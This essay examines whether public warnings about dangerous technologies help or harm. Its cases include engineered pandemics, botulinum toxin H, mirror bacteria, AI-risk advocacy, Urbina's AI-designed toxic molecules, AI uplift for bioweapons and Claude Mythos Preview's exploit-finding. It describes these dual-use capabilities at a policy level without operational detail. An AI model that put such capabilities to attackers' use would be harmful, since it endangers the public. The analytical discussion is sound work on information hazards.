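The philosopher David Thorstad was one of the sceptics. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) examined the estimate by Toby Ord, a leading figure in effective altruism, that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Thorstad thought Ord gave far too little argument for so high a number. He had also struggled to get people in the movement to tell him what the threat was supposed to be. Earlier in the series, he wrote that some refused to give details even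 when he suggested that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation. One of them understood why he could not believe them without details and was prepared to accept that.

That person's position is at least consistent. Someone who thinks the details are dangerous enough may reasonably choose to leave a philosopher unconvinced. The position is much harder to defend when the movement wants public money or other people's careers, and the published estimates give outsiders little help in judging the risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, has put the existential risk from biological catastrophes at around 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone.

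Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that they set their own priorities mostly from historical weapons programmes and published experiments, and they would bet that such decisions rarely depend on how some speculative future threat would work. But Thorstad studied the same history and came to the opposite conclusion. Ord stresses that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists and built up huge stockpiles, while Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. The disagreement is about whether future technology will make attackers far more capable than the Soviets were, which history alone can't settle.

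In their guidance, Bakerlee and Alexanian concede the general charge that such caution is terrible for shared knowledge: "Agreed, it's awful." They accept that it limits coordination, constrains new thinking and makes it harder for newcomers to learn what is going on. They expect even the best possible compromise to be frustrating, and they note that the case for engaging with hazards is better for people in a position to reduce them. In a comment on the 2023 post, Alexanian also listed objections that people she respected might have to the guidance. Some might find it too secretive, while others might consider it an attention hazard itself because it advertises that people could come up with harmful information.

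### Botulinum toxin H

The best example of caution going wrong involves botulinum toxin, the poison that Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make. In 2013 researchers reported a new type. According to their two papers, its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and no existing antitoxin neutralised it. At their request, the journal let them publish without depositing the sequence in a public database, because no antitoxin yet existed.

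Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence because there was no treatment also limited how many research groups could develop one. Other laboratories eventually received the bacterium and tested it. They reported in the journal's 2016 volume that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two known types, and that the existing antitoxin for type A worked against it. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger used to justify it was largely a mistake.

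Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from the missing sequence. Other laboratories settled the question with samples of the organism, so slow sharing of the strain may have mattered as much. The researchers reasonably feared that the sequence could help somebody obtain the toxin. But they still published the papers, which created an attention hazard by telling the world about a supposedly untreatable poison, while withholding data that might have let other scientists show it was treatable.

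Lewis and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure would have been better here, partly because the worst case was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe. They would want stronger reasons to publicise a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, since the same change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine.

### The public warning about mirror bacteria

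In December 2024, 38 scientists publicised a possible global catastrophe in detail in one of the world's most widely read journals. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) warned about bacteria that nobody has yet made. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems depend on recognising molecular shapes, so they might barely respond to it, and the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

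Open Philanthropy, the funder that the 2023 forum post had called particularly cautious, contributed to this. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 it began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, which included mirror life. David Relman, who co-wrote the paper, said in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, an account of a talk at Stanford, that the scientists working on the problem had realised after several years that they could not disprove the danger.

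Adamala and colleagues discussed misuse openly. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on nutrients that exist only in laboratories, but they wrote that removing such safeguards would be comparatively easy once the organism existed, and that other people could copy the method. They thought drugs and resistant crops would be very unlikely to stop its spread. They therefore recommended preventing anyone from making it. They said funders should refuse to support the attempt and governments should consider monitoring purchases of some mirror-image ingredients, but research on mirror molecules for medicine could continue.

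The group's 300-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* gives a rationale for releasing all this. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort something like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. A reckless or malicious group would struggle to do that alone. The people most likely to create the organism were well-intentioned scientists and funders who did not know it was dangerous, and a warning could stop them while giving attackers very little they could use soon. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that several teams had begun taking steps towards mirror cells, and some of the paper's authors had once shared that goal.

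The argument is good, and publicity does least harm in cases like this, where the idea is hard to carry out and attackers need help from people whom the warning can reach. By the guidance's arithmetic, publicising a design ten years early adds ten years of exposure only if someone could use it during those years. If nobody can, the warning gives people ten years to build restrictions. The scientists also stressed how difficult the organism would be to make, whereas the American officials whose warnings reached al-Qaeda had said that germ weapons were easy to make.

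The case for publishing is weakest in the long run, because the warning will still be public if the technical barriers fall. The release rationale says that keeping those barriers high appears achievable with a sustained effort, so the case depends partly on governments and scientists making that effort for decades.

More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025 for the first conference on mirror bacteria. Some researchers objected to the direction of the discussion. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others argued that a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature. The scientists who issued the warning also thought the capability was at least a decade away, so much of the dispute is about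 when to impose restrictions and how broad they should be.

By the middle of 2026, scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on mirror life, Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quoted a synthetic biologist who said that pretty much everyone agreed with the title, but Ireland found that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might think. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect it. Adamala and colleagues had suggested research on detection in case prevention failed.

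The warning also gave newcomers an example to discuss. One reader commented on the forum post announcing the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* that a public example was an "epistemic boon" for the whole field, useful even to people who were privately more worried about something else. Another replied that experiments on bird flu had already provided examples. Neither could know whether any attacker had taken an interest in mirror bacteria, and it may be years before anyone knows.

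## Warnings about AI: faster development and easier misuse

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria spoke mainly to people who might otherwise have made the bacteria, and some of them gave up that goal. People who warn about advanced AI would like the engineers building it to respond the same way. Their critics think the warnings have had roughly the opposite effect, because hearing that a technology could be enormously powerful makes some people want to build it.

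A separate criticism is that when a company or laboratory announces that AI can help with weapons or hacking, criminals and governments may decide to try it. A warning could encourage this misuse without speeding up AI development, or the reverse, and the evidence for the two harms is quite different.

### How a warning might recruit builders

Crawford and colleagues raised this possibility in their 2019 guide to biological hazards. They wrote that even useful ideas in the hands of smart people can end in catastrophe if those ideas get enough attention and funding. They thought fears about the pace of AI development and investment were the best example. This stretches Bostrom's idea a little, since AI developers don't want to hurt anyone, but the mechanism is much the same. A warning draws attention to one powerful technology among the many that a clever person could work on.

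The usual example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for more than 20 years that advanced AI could kill everyone. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a republished *New York Times* profile, reports that in 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to found the company and might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. It is unclear how much Altman was teasing, since Yudkowsky wants all such companies shut down and considers OpenAI's management noticeably worse than its competitors'.

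According to the profile, Yudkowsky also introduced the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel became its first major investor, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in the introduction. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also counts Thiel's later conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress among the influences on what followed. Employees of top AI companies still sheepishly tell the *Times* reporter that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career.

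This is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the industry, but much weaker evidence that his *warnings* did, since introducing somebody to an investor is a favour rather than a warning. Yudkowsky also started out wanting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do everything a human brain can) himself. Hagey describes him as an early advocate of speeding up its arrival. Thiel and others may have responded to his enthusiasm and ignored his fear.

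The best reason to think that a few writers could have made a difference is that the subject was so unfashionable. Altman recalled in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a project to build it. When most respectable people think a goal is silly, a small group that takes it seriously can give a founder confidence and recruits. Altman's account may exaggerate his isolation, though, since founders tend to remember having been brave and alone.

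Yudkowsky's critics argue online that he mainly got people interested in AI and helped create two leading companies, which by his own standards made matters worse. Some of his defenders reply that AGI would otherwise have come from a financial firm or a technology giant with no interest in safety. In saying so, they concede that the warnings affected who built AI. Their reply also looks less reassuring than it once did, because a technology giant has owned DeepMind since 2014.

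### The physicists and the atomic bomb

When the *Times* reporter asked Yudkowsky whether he should worry more about AI's present harms, Yudkowsky compared this to telling Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to focus on factory workers poisoned by radium paint. Szilard's own story is also relevant to whether warning about a technology leads people to build it.

Szilard tried secrecy first, urging other physicists in early 1939 not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. That August, he helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The United States built the bomb, and Germany never came close to building one.

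The letter was only one of several causes of the American atomic bomb programme. The first official response was a committee that provided just $6,000 for experiments, and the effort grew to full scale only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The programme was also hardly an unintended consequence, since the letter was private and asked for faster research. Yudkowsky's part in OpenAI was probably also no more than one influence among several.

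The comparison more usefully suggests that the effect of a warning depends on its content. People who are told that an enemy may get a weapon first will naturally try to build it faster. Yudkowsky now warns that AI would kill everyone, including its makers, no matter who builds it, which gives anyone who believes him a reason to stop. But a listener can accept that AI will be powerful without accepting that it will kill everyone.

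### Whether the money would have come anyway

Companies have many reasons to build AI that have nothing to do with warnings, including ordinary commercial rivalry. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which emerged in a lawsuit and is quoted on Willison's blog, Altman proposed releasing a language model soon, before Stability or another competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. By the time of the *Times* profile, hundreds of millions of people were using products like ChatGPT every day, and investors hardly needed warnings of doom to see that AI was worth money.

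The early years are harder to judge. Some people arguing online point out that DeepMind and OpenAI both said they were building AGI when Google bought DeepMind and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, so that ambition was presumably part of what they were selling. Others say that investors were responding to technical results, and that most executives at the time thought of AI as a set of specialised tools. Both could be partly right. Warnings may have led to a few organisations being founded some years early, and their products may then have attracted the money.

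Even if the warnings did speed up AI development, they may have been worth it. Suppose that, without them, dangerous AI would arrive in 30 years, with 100 people working on safety throughout, for a total of 3,000 person-years. If warnings bring the date forward by five years but raise the number of people to 400, the total is 10,000. Even 120 people would be enough to break even. These numbers are invented, and person-years leave out other effects of an earlier date. Laws and treaties take time to agree on, and extra researchers can't make up for the lost years. On the other hand, safety work may go better once there are real systems to study.

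Private conversations also cannot easily replace public warnings when the aim is a law or a treaty. Some effective altruists argue that the analogy with biology is misleading here. Biological weapons are banned internationally, and there are established bodies to report a disease to and standards for handling it, so someone worried about a pathogen can be discreet and still get something done. AI had almost none of this when the warnings began to spread, and its possible harms affect computers, infrastructure and politics as well as human bodies. An AI campaigner who followed the rules of discretion that work tolerably for pathogens could therefore have nobody to tell.

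Yudkowsky began appealing to the general public in early 2023. He told TIME he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, and at a White House briefing a reporter brought up his March article calling for a halt to AI development. No halt followed. In the 2025 profile, the *Times* reporter saw essentially no chance of stopping AI through treaties and described the American government as set on accelerating it. By then, the warnings had not achieved most of what they were meant to, though any effect they had in speeding up AI had already occurred.

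### A drug company's 40,000 toxic molecules

The criticism about attackers is easier to examine because there are particular announcements to look at. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how people could misuse AI in its field. The company's researchers and their co-authors later wrote, "The thought had never previously struck us."

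In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used a company's drug-design software to design toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, therefore treats the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect such software, not how toxic its suggestions are.

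Urbina and colleagues published their paper as a warning and withheld the details of their approach, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins, a co-author, describes the paper's history in his presentation *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission, the editor and reviewers then cut further details, and publication took five months. Afterwards the White House and the FBI contacted Ekins, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and *The Economist* took an interest, and several companies got in touch with business ideas. He concluded that publishing had increased engagement with the problem, "but should it have even happened?"

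It is an open question whether the paper was an attention hazard, and Ekins does not call it one. If experienced drug designers had never thought of this misuse, the idea was new to many readers, which makes the paper an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. The attention hazard would come from the headlines that followed. The software was similar to open-source programs that anybody could download, so a reader who wanted to try the misuse would not have needed the company's version.

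However, few terrorists need a long list of candidate poisons. Aum Shinrikyo's chemist needed only a university library to settle on sarin, and 40,000 more suggestions would not have made sarin any easier to produce or spread. A government with a weapons programme could do more with such a list, but its chemists could also have thought of generating one themselves. The risk is therefore probably modest, at least until poisons become much easier to make.

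The benefits are also hard to measure, but work on safeguards has continued. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, tested a way of adding errors to the sensitive parts of a chemical dataset so that models trained on it make poor predictions about those parts. They found that leaving out the sensitive data didn't work, because the models could extrapolate to it.

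### Is the biological danger real?

Warnings about AI and biological weapons have been more contentious, because some critics doubt the danger itself. They most often cite a RAND Corporation study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and the plans were about equally viable. On that evidence, public warnings drew attention to a tool that did not help much.

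Models have improved a great deal since that result. In April 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A written test can't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so it is still uncertain how much danger this adds. But it is no longer reasonable to assume that models' knowledge is too limited to matter.

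People who publicise the risk reply, with some justification, that warnings lead to safeguards. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make such weapons. A company could add protections like these quietly, but they would cover only its own models. It would be harder to persuade competitors to adopt them, or legislators to require them, without explaining what they are for.

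### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much more prominent announcement on 7 April 2026, saying that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first.

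Anthropic had told attackers that the capability existed while keeping the tool away from them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June but did not call the announcement an attention hazard. The label is debatable. It fits to the extent that the announcement made people look again at what existing models could do, but not where the ability was new.

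Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) on tests that mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws. Attackers who read about this could not get the model. But if other models kept to the trend, they would reach the same level around November, so restricting access gave defenders only months.

Mythos Preview's advantage in *finding* flaws was less clear. A security start-up said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The announcement looks most like an attention hazard here, because an attacker who concluded from the headlines that AI was good at finding flaws could act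 on it at once with models that anyone could use.

Capable attackers probably learned little from it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes state-level groups using AI for partly autonomous attacks. If Lewis and colleagues are right, the people to worry about are less skilled criminals who had not yet thought of trying.

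Sceptics thought Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". They had some grounds for doubt in April, when Quinn reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons that made Mythos look unimpressive had used an earlier version of the model, or tests that were too easy to show a difference. The April version completed the attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had managed even once.

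The sceptics had a point about incentives. When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, it also tells rivals and investors that it has built something remarkable. The announcement could therefore speed up development as well as encourage misuse.

Defences may also have improved. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that funding may have contributed as much to the surge as the model did, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that key people who had refused to believe earlier warnings now did, and that the major companies seemed to be cooperating.

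Anthropic could have contacted its partners privately, which would have secured much of the same software. But then it could not have told everyone else to install updates faster, which Epoch AI thinks will be necessary once such abilities are widely available. A secret shared among so many companies also might not have lasted long.

### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

None of this identifies an attacker who turned to AI because of the announcement. Researchers can at least count attacks on software, and the best-known figures come from *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş. They searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that malicious programs had exploited before anyone disclosed them publicly. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and afterwards the volume of attacks grew by as much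 as 100,000 times.

This appears to be strong evidence for keeping quiet. Someone was already exploiting each flaw, but disclosure was followed by many more attacks from people who presumably had not known about it.

But disclosure is also a data hazard, because it reveals which program has the flaw and often roughly where, and the repair itself can reveal what was wrong. If attacks rise 1,000-fold, the details might account for a 500-fold increase and the attention for a doubling, or the details for a 10-fold increase and the attention for a further 100-fold. Counting attacks before and after disclosure can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show what would have happened without disclosure, when the original attackers could have kept attacking people who didn't know they needed protection.

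A better test would compare flaws that researchers disclosed in equal detail, only some of which made the news. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because journalists prefer to cover serious flaws, which attackers would favour anyway. The Mythos announcement also differs from the disclosure of a flaw because it mainly described what a model could do, and such a general claim helps an attacker far less than knowing where a flaw is. The increase that Bilge and Dumitraş measured is therefore a poor guide to how many people such an announcement would inspire.
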